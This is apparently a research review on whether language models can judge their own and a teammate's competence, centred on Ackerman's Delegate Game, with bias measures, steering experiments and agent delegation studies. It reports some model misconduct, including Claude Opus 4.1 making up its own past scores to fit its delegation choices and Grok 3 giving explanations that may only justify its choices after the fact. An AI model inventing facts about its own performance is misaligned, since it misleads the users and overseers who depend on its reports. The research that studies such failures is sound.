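*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested for such a gap with truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference between averages than the best probe was. Karvonen had found a similar pattern with chess skill. On games with random openings, a vector taken from the probe raised the 8-layer model's win rate to 24.7%, compared with 31.3% for the difference between averages. If steering along a probe's direction fails, this is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the information, because it may use it in a slightly different form.

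### Estimates of a user's competence

More recent work has applied these methods to assistants and their users. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) took the average activations for statements like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for statements like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They did this for three open models, two from Google's Gemma-2 family and Meta's Llama-3-8B, to get an expertise vector for each. They then scored a user's apparent expertise by measuring how far the activations pointed in the vector's direction. When users asked a professional question, the score was generally higher if they mentioned a relevant job than if they mentioned an unrelated one. The score also varied with things that shouldn't matter, such as the user's income.

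Steering Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B towards expertise with the vector raised the reading level of their answers, and steering them away from it made the answers simpler. Fuentes and Mueller then used the same vector while the models judged résumés for an IT job. Gemma-2-2B recommended hiring 49.6% of candidates without steering, 74.6% when steered towards expertise and 24.8% when steered away from it. For Llama-3-8B, steering away from expertise cut the rate from 95.3% to 41.2%.

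Without steering, however, the candidates Llama rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. Fuentes and Mueller report that Llama relied more on other attributes, such as adaptability and teamwork. An intervention can therefore show that changing a representation changes a decision, even though the model may normally decide on other grounds. A good test should also check whether, without steering, differences in the representation predict differences in what the model does.

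A second vector, based on the difference between résumés that suited a job and résumés that didn't, separated Llama's accepted and rejected candidates much better. Subtracting it reduced the hiring rate to 2.7%. That is closer to judging skill from a record, since a résumé lists what someone has done. But Fuentes and Mueller took this vector from the place in the network where it most favoured "Yes" over "No", so some of its strength comes from that selection.

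In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) more directly studied the decision to rely on someone. They wrote 2,000 conversations in which a user makes a claim that the assistant can't check. Each conversation has two helpful replies, one that relies on the claim and one that doesn't. They then searched for changes to the activations that favour one kind of reply over the other. In all six models they tested, these changes made new replies more or less trusting, depending on the sign of the change.

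The result is hard to apply to skill. The conversations covered a user's ability, good intentions and integrity together, so a model steered towards trust might take the user to be more competent or merely more honest. Lasnier's team also learned separate sets of changes for the user's message and the assistant's reply, which had similar effects on trust but pointed in quite different directions. So finding a change that alters trust doesn't identify the one place where a model represents it.

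### Looking inside the Delegate Game

When a model in the Delegate Game has to reply with a single letter and no written reasoning, its activations must contain whatever it has learned from the teammate's 50 marks. Ackerman leaves the search for internal mechanisms to later work, which would look for the activations behind a model's confidence in its own answers and how it anticipates them. Ackerman doesn't list how a model represents the teammate's skill among the questions for that work. This may also be harder to find, because token probabilities give researchers some external evidence of a model's confidence in itself, but they have no similar evidence of its opinion of the teammate. Nobody seems to have published a study of a model's activations during the game.

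Such a study is feasible, since two of the models that Ackerman tested, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's V3, have public weights. Researchers could keep the questions the same, vary the number of right answers in the teammate's record from 0 to 50, and train a probe to predict that number from the model's activations. The probe's predictions might only reflect how often the word "correct" appears, so the prompt should also include the record of a second person who is not on the team. The researchers could then copy the activations that carry the estimate from a run with a teammate who is right 90% of the time into a run with one who is right 10% of the time. If the model uses this estimate, it should delegate as though it had the better teammate.

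Researchers would also have to test the model on the same questions with the copied activations in place but no teammate. If it becomes less accurate or less confident, it may be delegating more because the change lowered its estimate of its own ability.

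## Choosing between answering and delegating

Let s be a model's chance of answering a question correctly and t its teammate's chance on the same question. To maximize the chance of a correct answer, the model should delegate when s is below t and answer when s is above t. This rule assumes that delegating carries no penalty and that all mistakes are equally bad. Otherwise, the comparison should be between expected losses, as in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026).

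Suppose a model gets 50% of questions right and its teammate gets 60%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the teammate is right 60% of the time whether or not the model is. Always answering scores 50% and always delegating scores 60%. If the model knew exactly which questions it would get wrong, it would answer the others and delegate those. The team would then score

50% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%.

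A more realistic model has only a weak signal. Say it can sort the questions into two equal halves, and it gets 70% of one half right and 30% of the other. If it answers the easier half and delegates the harder one, the team scores

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 60% = 65%.

More generally, if a model answers a share a of the questions and gets a fraction A of those right, and the teammate's accuracy is t, the team scores aA + (1 − a)t. That is a(A − t) more than always delegating would score, so answering helps only if the model is more accurate than the teammate on the questions it keeps. If a signal correctly split the questions into an easier half, on which the model was 55% accurate, and a harder half, on which it was 45% accurate, the signal would still be useless with this teammate. Answering the easier half would give the team 57.5%, less than the 60% the teammate would score alone.

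Whether to split the questions at all depends on the teammate. This table shows what the 70/30 signal is worth with four different teammates.

| Teammate's accuracy | Better member alone | Answer the easier half, delegate the rest | Perfect knowledge of own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 45% | 60% |
| 40% | 50% | 55% | 70% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | 90% |

With this signal, splitting the questions beats the better member's score only if the teammate's accuracy is between 30% and 70%. A model that ignored the teammate's record could not determine whether the teammate was in that range. A model that used the record but had no signal about its own errors could at best match the better member, because delegating questions at random gives a score between the two members' scores. A model therefore has to use both estimates to beat the better member reliably.

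### How the teams scored

Ackerman used this standard for the Delegate Game, comparing each team's accuracy with that of its better member. Only teams with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat their better member on any of the four question sets, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In the large majority of cases, the team was much less accurate than its better member.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gains are similar in size to the 5-point gain from the 70/30 signal in the example, but the comparison is rough because the possible gain depends on how evenly matched the two members are. General ability was not enough to produce gains this large, since stronger models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, did not match Sonnet, which dates from October 2024.

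A model can tie with the better member of its team by identifying which member is better overall and then answering everything or delegating everything, even if it can't tell its hard questions from its easy ones. If the team scores far below its better member, the model has given a large share of the questions to the weaker member, which is a cruder mistake than misjudging individual questions.

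### Two measures of bias

A model can make this mistake by answering too much or by delegating too much. To tell which, Ackerman defines a teammate-weighted confidence score,

TWC = FPR × t − FNR × (1 − t),

where t is the teammate's accuracy. FPR, the false positive rate, is the percentage of questions that the model chose to answer despite getting them wrong in the baseline test. FNR, the false negative rate, is the percentage that it chose to delegate despite getting them right. A positive score means that the model answers too much, and a negative score means that it delegates too much. The weights reflect the idea that needless delegation is a stronger sign of underconfidence when the teammate is weak, and that wrongly keeping a question is a stronger sign of overconfidence when the teammate is strong.

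Suppose a model got 50 of 100 questions right in the baseline test and has a teammate with 60% accuracy. In the game, it answers 40 of the questions it had got wrong and delegates 5 of those it had got right. FPR is 40% and FNR is 5%, so

TWC = 0.40 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.22.

If this model's answers stay the same, it gets 45 of the 85 questions it keeps right, and its teammate gets about 9 of the other 15. The team scores 54%, compared with 60% for the teammate alone.

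The example calculates both rates as percentages of all the questions, which is the literal reading of Ackerman's definitions. More commonly, FPR is a share of the questions the model got wrong, and FNR is a share of those it got right. With those definitions, both rates in the example would double, and the score would be 0.44.

A score of zero does not necessarily mean that a model is playing well. The model with the 70/30 signal should delegate everything to a teammate with 80% accuracy. If it does, FPR is zero and FNR is 50%, so its score is −0.10 and it looks underconfident. With a teammate at 20%, it should answer everything, and then it looks overconfident at +0.10. Ackerman acknowledges that the score mixes bias with calibration, and offers a probability-weighted confidence score for models that return token probabilities:

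PWC = (K − D) / (K + D).

Let pᵢ be the probability the model assigned to its top answer to question i in the baseline test, and tᵢ the teammate's accuracy. K is the sum of the gaps |pᵢ − tᵢ| over all questions the model answered itself even though pᵢ was below tᵢ. D is the same sum over all questions it delegated even though pᵢ was above tᵢ. If the probabilities are calibrated, each gap is the average number of points lost by making the wrong choice, so K is the expected loss from answering too much and D is the expected loss from delegating too much.

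Suppose a model's teammate has a 60% chance of answering correctly. The model answers two questions on which its own chances are 30% and 50%, delegates one on which its chance is 70%, and follows the rule on all the others. The loss from answering, K, is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and the loss from delegating, D, is 0.1, so PWC is (0.4 − 0.1)/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.6. The score runs from −1, when all the loss comes from delegating, to +1, when it all comes from answering. It measures the direction of a model's mistakes, not their size, so a model that makes only one small mistake still scores −1 or +1.

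PWC also treats the model's probabilities as accurate. A model that puts 95% on every answer but is right half the time should delegate to a teammate with 60% accuracy, yet PWC would count it as underconfident for doing so. TWC instead judges decisions by what the model actually got right.

### Too little delegation and too much

Some models hardly delegated, even when the teammate had answered every question in the record correctly. After seeing 50 right answers out of 50, the ideal observer would put the teammate's chance of getting the next question right at 98%. A model that gets half its questions right and answers 80% of them itself would score about 60% with this teammate, when it could score 98% by delegating everything. On questions this hard, only extreme overconfidence could justify answering so many.

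OpenAI's models consistently leaned towards answering rather than delegating. Ackerman tested four of them on two kinds of question in two formats each, and found a significant bias towards answering in 15 of the 16 combinations. Ackerman suggests that reluctance to delegate may explain why GPT-5 did so poorly.

xAI's Grok 3 had the opposite problem, and both measures show a bias towards delegating. In three published examples from SimpleQA, it passed questions to a teammate that had got 5 of 50 right, which implies a chance of about 12%. Apart from testing the teammate's knowledge, the reason already described, it said that it wanted to gather more data on the teammate's capabilities and to give it an opportunity to contribute.

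It can be worth losing a point early on to learn about a partner. But after 50 results, another right answer would raise the ideal observer's estimate only from 12% to 13%. In these examples, Grok's T comes before the explanation, so the explanation can't have led to the choice and may be just an attempt to justify it. The explanation does show that the relevant information was available, because Grok stated the teammate's score correctly, said it had low confidence in the teammate, and often gave the same answer as in the baseline test.

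### Habit, poor estimate or poor use

Ackerman proposes three compatible explanations for the poor results. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may have given models a tendency to answer or to defer. Their confidence during the game may differ from their confidence in the baseline test. Or they may have a usable signal but not have learned how to use it.

The pattern among OpenAI's models is the best evidence that the bias against delegating is a habit. In slides for a 2026 conference, Ackerman attributes this bias in some models to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. But the study did not compare any model before and after this training, and models from one developer share much else, such as the text they learned from.

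In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, Liu (2026) gives a different account of how training could matter, arguing that models never practise delegation because developers train them to do whole tasks alone. In Liu's system, a stronger model directs a cheaper one to fix software bugs. When the stronger model could open the files, it read them itself and often wrongly concluded that the fix was already there, and the pair solved at most one of five test problems. Without file access, the stronger model had to send the cheaper one to look, and the pair solved two. They solved three when the stronger model could also ask for further rounds of exploration.

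Five problems are too few to establish much, and Liu reports that results vary between identical runs. Lack of practice would also be a better explanation for models delegating too little than for Grok 3 delegating too much.

The models seem unlikely to have misjudged their teammate's skill, since Grok 3 reported the score correctly and Opus 4.1's counts were off by one or two. Their estimates of their own ability are more doubtful. On the questions that models answered themselves, almost 30% of their answers differed from their baseline answers. A model's confidence may therefore have shifted too, and the baseline results used in both bias measures imperfectly predict what the model would get right in the game. Poor self-knowledge can explain why a model delegates the wrong questions. It explains less well why a model would hold back from delegating to a perfect teammate, because almost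 any reasonable estimate of its own ability would then favour delegating.

Some evidence from outside the Delegate Game supports the third explanation, that models fail to use a good signal. In the rock-paper-scissors experiments, LLaMA-3 still made poor choices when its prompt included the opponent's next move. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) studied how a statement of confidence affects the choice between answering and using a tool, such as a search. They let nine open models reason about a question and, just before the reasoning ended, inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". Everything before the inserted sentence was the same in both versions, and the models could reason further before choosing.

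The models called the tool more often after the sentence expressing doubt, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points. If a model could judge its own ability accurately, the doubt would lead it to call the tool only on questions it can't solve alone. But when the sentence changed a model's decision, the new choice suited the model's actual ability only 42% of the time at the median, 2 points more than if the changes had been made on random questions.

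So these models can base a choice on a statement of confidence, which counts against a general inability to act on confidence, but they mostly fail to check whether the statement matches their ability. In the Delegate Game, nobody supplies such a statement, and a model that replies with a single letter has no room to write one, so a confidence signal in its activations may only weakly affect its decision. The comparison is imperfect because Saxena and Upadhyay planted the statement, so they did not test how models use a signal of their own, and because the tool had no track record to weigh against the statement.

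A habit of delegating too much or too little mainly affects how many questions a model delegates, whereas a poor estimate of its own ability on each question mainly affects which ones. The reluctance to rely on a perfect teammate and Grok 3's deference to a terrible one both look like habits. Removing the habit wouldn't be enough for the team to beat its better member, because the model would still have to choose the right questions to delegate. Delegating by habit is also one way of failing to use a good estimate, so those two explanations overlap.

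Researchers could narrow this down by stating in the prompt how likely the model and its teammate each are to answer correctly, for example 30% for the model and 60% for the teammate. If the model still answered instead of delegating, a better estimate of these chances would not help it.

### How readily newer models delegate

Models newer than those in the Delegate Game often work as agents that can start helpers (called subagents or workers) and assign them parts of a task. Several studies from 2026 report how often they do so. These rates are evidence of how willing the models are to delegate, but not of whether they can infer a helper's skill. The helpers are often copies of the same model, and the lead model usually sees no record of their past successes and failures. It may delegate to save time or keep its own context short, without judging who is better at the task.

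Even with identical tools and prompts, models differ widely in how much they delegate and whether it helps. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, had models rebuild computer programs without seeing the source code. In a comparison of model families on 30 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models started 3.1 to 5.0 workers per task, and their teams scored 2.6 to 8.9 points more than the same models working alone. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 started as many as 4.8 workers per task, but its team scored 4 points less than the model alone. Claude Opus 4.7 started only 0.3 workers per task when the prompt let it decide when and how to delegate.

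That reluctance to delegate seems to have lowered Opus 4.7's score. With the short prompt, its team did no better than the model alone on the full set of 200 tasks. With detailed instructions to use workers at every stage, it started about one worker per task and gained 4 to 6 points, at up to twice the cost. Its successor, Opus 4.8, delegated and gained 5.9 points on the smaller set.

How often a model delegates is also a poor guide to whether delegation helps it. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its attempts at accounting tasks, compared with 12% to 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5. But Fable's score changed by less than a point when it was allowed to use subagents. The study attributes heavy delegation to the models' preferences, because models that delegated more did not gain more from it.

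These preferences can differ between models from the same developer. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave models large collections of documents to review, with prompts that neither required nor prohibited subagents. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs and Fable in 44, while Claude Opus 5 never did. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, never delegated either, although GPT-5.6 readily started workers when Samway's team told it to lead a team. If post-training creates these preferences, the prompt can partly override them.

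*Lost in Delegation* (2026) tested a choice closer to the one in the quiz. A lead model could answer a question from memory or pass it to another agent that could look things up. It answered from memory 21% of the time, which is risky for questions about events after its training data ends, because models without tools got at most 6% of those right. Forcing the lead to delegate did not solve the problem. Whether delegation was optional or forced, accuracy was about 10 points lower on these newer questions than on older ones, while a single agent that used the tools itself was about equally accurate on both.

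## Separating a model's knowledge of itself from its knowledge of the teammate

How often a model delegates depends on its habits, its view of the teammate and its view of itself, so a delegation rate alone can't show what the model knows about itself. The Delegate Game lets a researcher hold part of this fixed. To test other-modelling, the researcher can keep the questions the same and change the teammate's record. To test self-modelling, the researcher can keep the record the same and look at which questions the model delegates. The teammate's score can't explain those choices because it is the same for every question. A model that knows where it is weak should mostly delegate questions that it got wrong in the baseline test.

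The two tests aren't fully independent, because the right choice depends on how the model's chance of answering correctly compares with its teammate's. Suppose a model knows it is weak in physics but has judged from the record that its teammate is even weaker. It will rightly keep the physics questions, and a researcher who looks only at its baseline results will think it doesn't know its own weakness. This can happen only if models form a view of the teammate's strengths by topic or difficulty, which hasn't been tested.

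### How well delegation tracks a model's own errors

*How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* first measured self-modelling by comparing a model's accuracy on the questions it kept with its baseline accuracy on all the questions in the game. On GPQA, six of nine models did significantly better on the questions they kept, typically by about 25 percentage points. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* tested 11 models and found a significant gain for eight on GPQA but only two on SimpleQA.

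This gain depends on more than self-knowledge. GPT-4o did not show it on SimpleQA because it answered too many questions itself, and Claude 3 Haiku did not because it delegated too many. DeepSeek's model too often replaced a correct baseline answer with a wrong one during the game. This is a bigger risk with short-answer questions, where a new guess is almost always wrong, than with four-option questions, where it is right at least a quarter of the time. The second interim report therefore also calculated the correlation between choosing to answer a question and having got it right in the baseline test. On this measure, most of the models showed some self-knowledge on all four question sets, and the differences between the sets were less apparent. The highest correlation was 0.32. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model delegated exactly the questions it had got wrong.

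Even this correlation could arise without self-knowledge. If long questions are harder for a model and it delegates long questions, its delegation will track its errors although it has consulted only the length. A *partial correlation* removes this effect. One first predicts both the choice to answer and the baseline result from the length, and then correlates what is left over. For a single control it is

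(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)),

where r is the original correlation, and a and b are the correlations of length with the choice and with the result. If r is 0.3 and length has a correlation of −0.5 with both, then the partial correlation is 0.05/0.75, or about 0.07. Most of the apparent self-knowledge was just question length.

Ackerman controlled for several such features at once in the final study. Many models still had a significant partial correlation with baseline correctness, but few had one on all four question sets, and the highest for any model on any set was about 0.3, across 17 models. Newer models tended to have higher correlations. Ackerman found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions, or between multiple-choice and short-answer formats.

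A model with an imperfect signal cannot reach the maximum correlation of 1, so a value of 0.3 is not as low as it seems. The signal in the earlier example sorts the questions into two halves, and the model gets 70% of the first half and 30% of the second right. A model that used this signal perfectly, answering the first half and delegating the second, would have a correlation of only 0.4. The signal would rank a right answer above a wrong one 70% of the time, counting ties as half, which is near the top of the range that Ackerman found for token probabilities. The best result may therefore be low as much because the signal is poor as because the model uses it poorly.

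Ackerman therefore also used answer entropy. If token probabilities reflect an internal confidence signal, the correlation between baseline entropy and delegation shows how much the model uses that signal, regardless of how well the signal predicts errors. Most of the models with available probabilities showed a significant partial correlation on both multiple-choice sets, and the highest was nearly 0.5. The maximum possible correlation is again below 1, because a yes-or-no choice can't match a continuous quantity exactly. If entropy followed a bell curve, a model that delegated exactly the more uncertain half of the questions would have a correlation of about 0.8.

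In the first interim report's GPQA results, a one-standard-deviation rise in entropy went with odds of delegating that were about 5 times as high for Grok 3 and about 8 times as high for GPT-4. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 3 to 23 for GPT-4. For both models, entropy predicted delegation better than the correctness of the baseline answer did, as one would expect if the models were responding to their own uncertainty.

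Models did worse on the entropy measure in thinking mode, but this isn't good evidence that reasoning harms self-knowledge. After reasoning, a model usually puts nearly all its probability on one option, so entropy varies too little from question to question to show much correlation.

### Cues in the question

The controls matter because the models relied heavily on visible features of the questions, including ones that misled them. Almost 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction, with models delegating more of the questions they were better at. For example, several models tended to delegate factual questions with a numerical answer, although they had done better than average on those. *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept delegating questions whose answer was a person, although its score on them was average. In another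 case, a model delegated more of the GPQA questions that people had rated difficult, although its own accuracy did not vary with those ratings.

These choices would make sense for someone guessing how an average person would do. To measure this guess directly, Ackerman asked the models what percentage of college-educated people would get each question right. The models chose among seven ranges, from under 5% to over 80%, and Ackerman averaged the midpoints of the ranges, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. A model that put half its probability on 20–40% and half on 40–60% would have an estimate of 40%. Combined with the other surface cues, this estimate often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own correctness or entropy did.

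Controlling for a model's estimate of how many people would know an answer may also remove some real self-knowledge. People often judge what others know by what they know themselves, and a model might do the same, giving a high estimate because it is sure of the answer itself. On the other hand, the models may use cues that nobody has measured, which would make the remaining correlation too high. It isn't obvious which error is larger.

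A third possibility is that developers trained some models to know which kinds of question they are bad at. A model could have this knowledge about itself without access to an internal signal on each question. Ackerman can't rule this out, but notes that models from many developers succeed and they do just as well on obscure factual questions, for which such training is unlikely.

### Taking parts of the game away

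In the standard multiple-choice game, the letter T, which delegates the question to the teammate, competes with A, B, C and D to be the model's one reply. That competition alone could produce the right pattern of delegation. At temperature 0, a model gives the reply with the highest internal score. Suppose T always scores 2. On a question the model can answer, one of the other letters scores 4, so the model gives that letter. On a question it can't answer, none of A to D scores above 1, so it replies T. The model then delegates exactly the questions it can't answer, without comparing its chances with the teammate's.

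A reader of the first interim report asked about the unusual extra option and suggested having the model decide whether to delegate before answering. The final study tests this with some of the models that had done well. These models first say only whether they want to answer or delegate, and see the question again if they choose to answer. Delegation still generally followed baseline entropy, but less closely. This may be because competition between the letters explained part of the original result, or because the more awkward instructions confused the models, as Ackerman suggests.

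Ackerman also ran a version without a teammate, called the "Pass Game". A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and passing scores zero, so a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. The results were broadly similar, which supports the view that a model's choice of which questions to answer itself mostly reflects something other than the teammate. But compared with delegating, passing was more closely related to the estimate of what people in general would know. It also seemed less closely related to entropy, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

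The simplest test is to ask the model how confident it is that it would get a question right. In most cases, this stated confidence depended more on surface cues and less on baseline entropy than delegation did. Ackerman had expected this. A model has read many statements of confidence and can produce one that suits the question, but it has seen few examples of how to play the Delegate Game. The teammate's record may also help by showing that someone else finds different questions hard. This comparison doesn't isolate that effect, since asking for a percentage differs from asking for a choice in many other ways.

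### When a model can see its own marks

The early runs that showed models their own results are the clearest case of self-knowledge that an outsider could also have. After disappointing results on SimpleQA, Ackerman added a line to each of the 50 questions in the prompt, stating whether the model's own answer had been right. The line appeared above the one about the teammate, in the same format. *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* reports that the models then chose much better which SimpleQA questions to keep. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the models' self-knowledge had improved.

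But the models' explanations cited the visible record. To test how much of the choice this record could explain, Ackerman gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the record that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had seen, including the marks, and asked it whether the player in the record was likely to get each new question right. Gemini had no access to Sonnet's internal state, yet its guesses significantly predicted which questions Sonnet delegated.

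A model that sees its own record in the prompt can judge itself the same way it judges a teammate. Suppose the record shows that it got 4 of 20 questions about dates right and 12 of 20 about places. It can estimate its chance of getting a new question of either kind right, just as it would for a teammate who was better at biology than at physics. The calculation is the same whether the record is labelled "you" or "your teammate", and anyone who reads the prompt can do it, so the model has no advantage in estimating its own ability this way.

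The record did not fully explain Sonnet's choices. Whether Sonnet had answered a question correctly in the baseline test still helped to predict its choice after controlling for Gemini's guess and the other cues (P < 0.001). For Grok 3, the same effect fell just short of significance. Sonnet's result is some evidence of private information, but Gemini's guess was a crude control. Gemini could only answer yes or no, so its guess would be the same whether it gave Sonnet a 55% or a 95% chance of being right. Sonnet could have used the same record to make that finer distinction, which would then have looked like introspection in the analysis. A numerical estimate from Gemini would have been a stricter control.

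One could also give a model another player's marks, labeled as its own. The model would be following those marks if it then delegated the questions the other player was bad at, and using some other information if it kept delegating the questions it was bad at itself.

### Opus 4.1's invented scores

As already described, Claude Opus 4.1 stated the teammate's score nearly correctly but, having no record of its own score, made one up. The invented score varied across the published explanations. In one, Opus claimed to have got 11 of 50 right (22%), and so delegated. In two others, it claimed 32 right (64%), and so answered. In a fourth, it claimed 32 *wrong*, which made it exactly as good as its teammate at 36%, and said it had no confident knowledge of the subject, but answered anyway. In another, it correctly noted that it didn't have its own score.

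Opus's estimate of the teammate's score hardly changed because the evidence for it was in the prompt. The prompt had no such evidence for Opus's estimate of its own score. That estimate wasn't a rough memory of real performance either, since none of the tested models scored as low as 22% on multiple-choice questions. Ackerman suggests that Opus adjusted the estimate to fit the decision it was about to make, or made the decision to fit the estimate. Either is possible, because the explanations come before the decisions. A handful of selected examples can't show how often this happened, and Opus may have decided in some other way when it had to reply with a single letter. Still, when a model justifies its delegation, what it says about the teammate is probably more reliable than what it says about itself.

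### Learning from one's own successes and failures

If models can judge a teammate from its record, they might also learn about their own ability from their own results. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* by offering models nine contracts in a row to write short Python programs. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. The researchers kept earlier contracts, programs and results in the context, and instructed the model to treat its past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

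Barkan's team drew the contracts from two groups of tasks, one that all the models could solve and one that none of them could. They used all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so each new contract had a 50% chance of being solvable regardless of the earlier ones. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents per contract.

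GPT-4.1 learned almost nothing. It kept predicting success about as often as at the start, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. GPT-4.5 and other Claude Sonnet models also earned much more by the end. But every model remained overconfident, with an average predicted chance of success above 50% even on the ninth contract, and most became only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

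A model can earn more without getting better at telling the tasks apart. Take the 70/30 signal again. A model that has it but accepts every contract earns nothing. If the model accepts only the better half, it succeeds on 70% of those and fails on 30%, which earns 40 cents per accepted contract and 20 cents per contract offered. The results in the context have taught it to accept fewer contracts, without improving its signal.

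So the models that improved learned roughly how often they fail, which one can also learn about a teammate from a record. They learned little about which tasks they fail. Nine contracts may be too few for that, because it is hard to see what a handful of failures have in common.

Models remain overconfident about themselves after eight contracts, even though they can count a teammate's right answers well enough. This is weaker evidence of a failure to learn than it seems, because a model may start with strong expectations about itself. Someone with no prior opinion who saw four successes and four failures would put the chance of another success at 50%. If a model starts as though it had already succeeded on 16 of 20 similar tasks, the same eight results lower its estimate only to 20/28, or 71%. A teammate in the Delegate Game has no such history and comes with 50 results. A fair comparison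 would give models records of equal length for themselves and for a stranger.

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models acted on their stated chances of success. They mostly did, accepting a contract when the stated chance was above some threshold. Because the models were cautious, a modest fall in stated confidence could lead to a large fall in the number of contracts they accepted. In the contract experiments, the main problem was that the models estimated their chances badly, whereas in the rock-paper-scissors experiments models made good forecasts and ignored them. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model that can reason privately might solve the task before estimating its chances. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have since had successors.

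Working on a task gives a model a different kind of experience, because it isn't told whether each step was right. In another experiment, Barkan's team gave ten models real software bugs to fix and asked them to estimate their chance of success after each action. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on the bugs they eventually fixed, but it also rose slowly on the bugs they failed to fix. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident.

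A memory test in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) gave a similar result to the contracts. Telling the models whether they had been right lowered their stated confidence, especially with longer lists to remember. But after controlling for other factors, their confidence did not differ significantly between the items they got right and those they got wrong.

### A sentence of doubt

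Text about a model's own state can also change its decisions, even when no evidence supports that text. Saxena and Upadhyay inserted sentences expressing confidence or doubt, which strongly affected whether models used a tool, though mostly on the wrong questions. In one example, a Qwen3 model considered whether Gandhi had watched the television series *Bonanza*. It recalled that he died in 1948 and that the series began in 1959, and concluded that he could not have. After the sentence "I do not feel confident in my answer" was inserted, the model searched the web for the two dates.

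Models' tool use partly reflects whether they need help. In 17 of the 18 combinations of open model and task, with no inserted sentence, models used the tool more on questions they failed alone than on questions they could solve. The median difference was 5.6 percentage points, about a quarter of the effect of replacing an inserted sentence expressing confidence with one expressing doubt.

The effect also depends on whose doubt the sentence expresses. Saxena and Upadhyay compared the first-person sentences with versions about an expert, such as "An expert is not confident in this answer". The first-person version had at least as large an effect in 16 of the 18 cases, and the exceptions were two Qwen3 models on one of the tasks. For one Gemma model, the difference between doubt and confidence was 66.5 points in the first person and 37.2 with an expert. If the models treated the sentence as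 evidence about the answer, an expert's doubt should count for more than their own. A plausible reason for the result is that in ordinary text, people who have just admitted they are unsure usually go and check. The model may be following this pattern without treating the sentence as information about itself.

The models often answered without the tool, and its quality does not fully explain why. When the prompt offered a free expert that always returned a correct answer, the open models still answered between 19% and 96% of the questions themselves, depending mostly on the task. Between 11% and 45% of those answers were to questions they had failed when working alone.

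### Changing an answer that the model cannot see

Knowing that one is likely to be right is different from knowing what one would say. Someone with a name on the tip of her tongue may be sure she knows it but be unable to say it. Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answers. The model sees a question from the baseline test, is told that its earlier answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one. The earlier answer is hidden, and the claim that it was wrong is sometimes false. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have answered and avoid it.

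Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is different. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version, which told the model that its response had been lost in transmission and asked it to choose again. The score is the extra change as a share of the extra change that was possible:

(change in the game − change in the neutral version) / (100% − change in the neutral version).

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game scores 30/80, or 0.375. Many models scored above zero, and newer and larger ones were more likely to succeed. But even the best changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

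A model could also score above zero without predicting its own answer, by picking an option at random, picking an implausible one, or making its choice noisier. Ackerman tested each of these strategies.

- A model that picked at random would do no better than chance on questions it had previously got wrong. Nearly all the models did better than that, including all those that had changed their answers more in the game.
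- A model that picked implausible options would avoid the option it had ranked second in the baseline test. Most models favoured it, though for several Ackerman couldn't rule this strategy out.
- A noisier model would often land on its second choice too, so the second test can't detect it. But noise would spread the probability more evenly, and entropy would be higher in the game than in the baseline test.

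The last two tests need probabilities for each option, so they exclude models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* reports figures for four models that show how their results on the tests differ. A model that changed its answer at random would pick its second choice a third of the time.

| Model | Changed to its second choice, GPQA | Changed to its second choice, SimpleMC | Change in entropy, GPQA | Change in entropy, SimpleMC |
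|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.7% | 70.8% | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 73.1% | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| Grok 3 | 71.1% | 60.5% | +0.10 | +0.18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.9% | 60.6% | +0.19 | +0.30 |

All four models moved towards their second choice, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o became more certain while Grok 3 and Gemini became less certain. The neutral version did not raise entropy in Grok 3 or Gemini, so the request to change seems to have caused the increase. Higher entropy leaves noise as a possible explanation, but it doesn't prove that a model failed to predict its own answer, because an unusual prompt with a hidden answer may be confusing.

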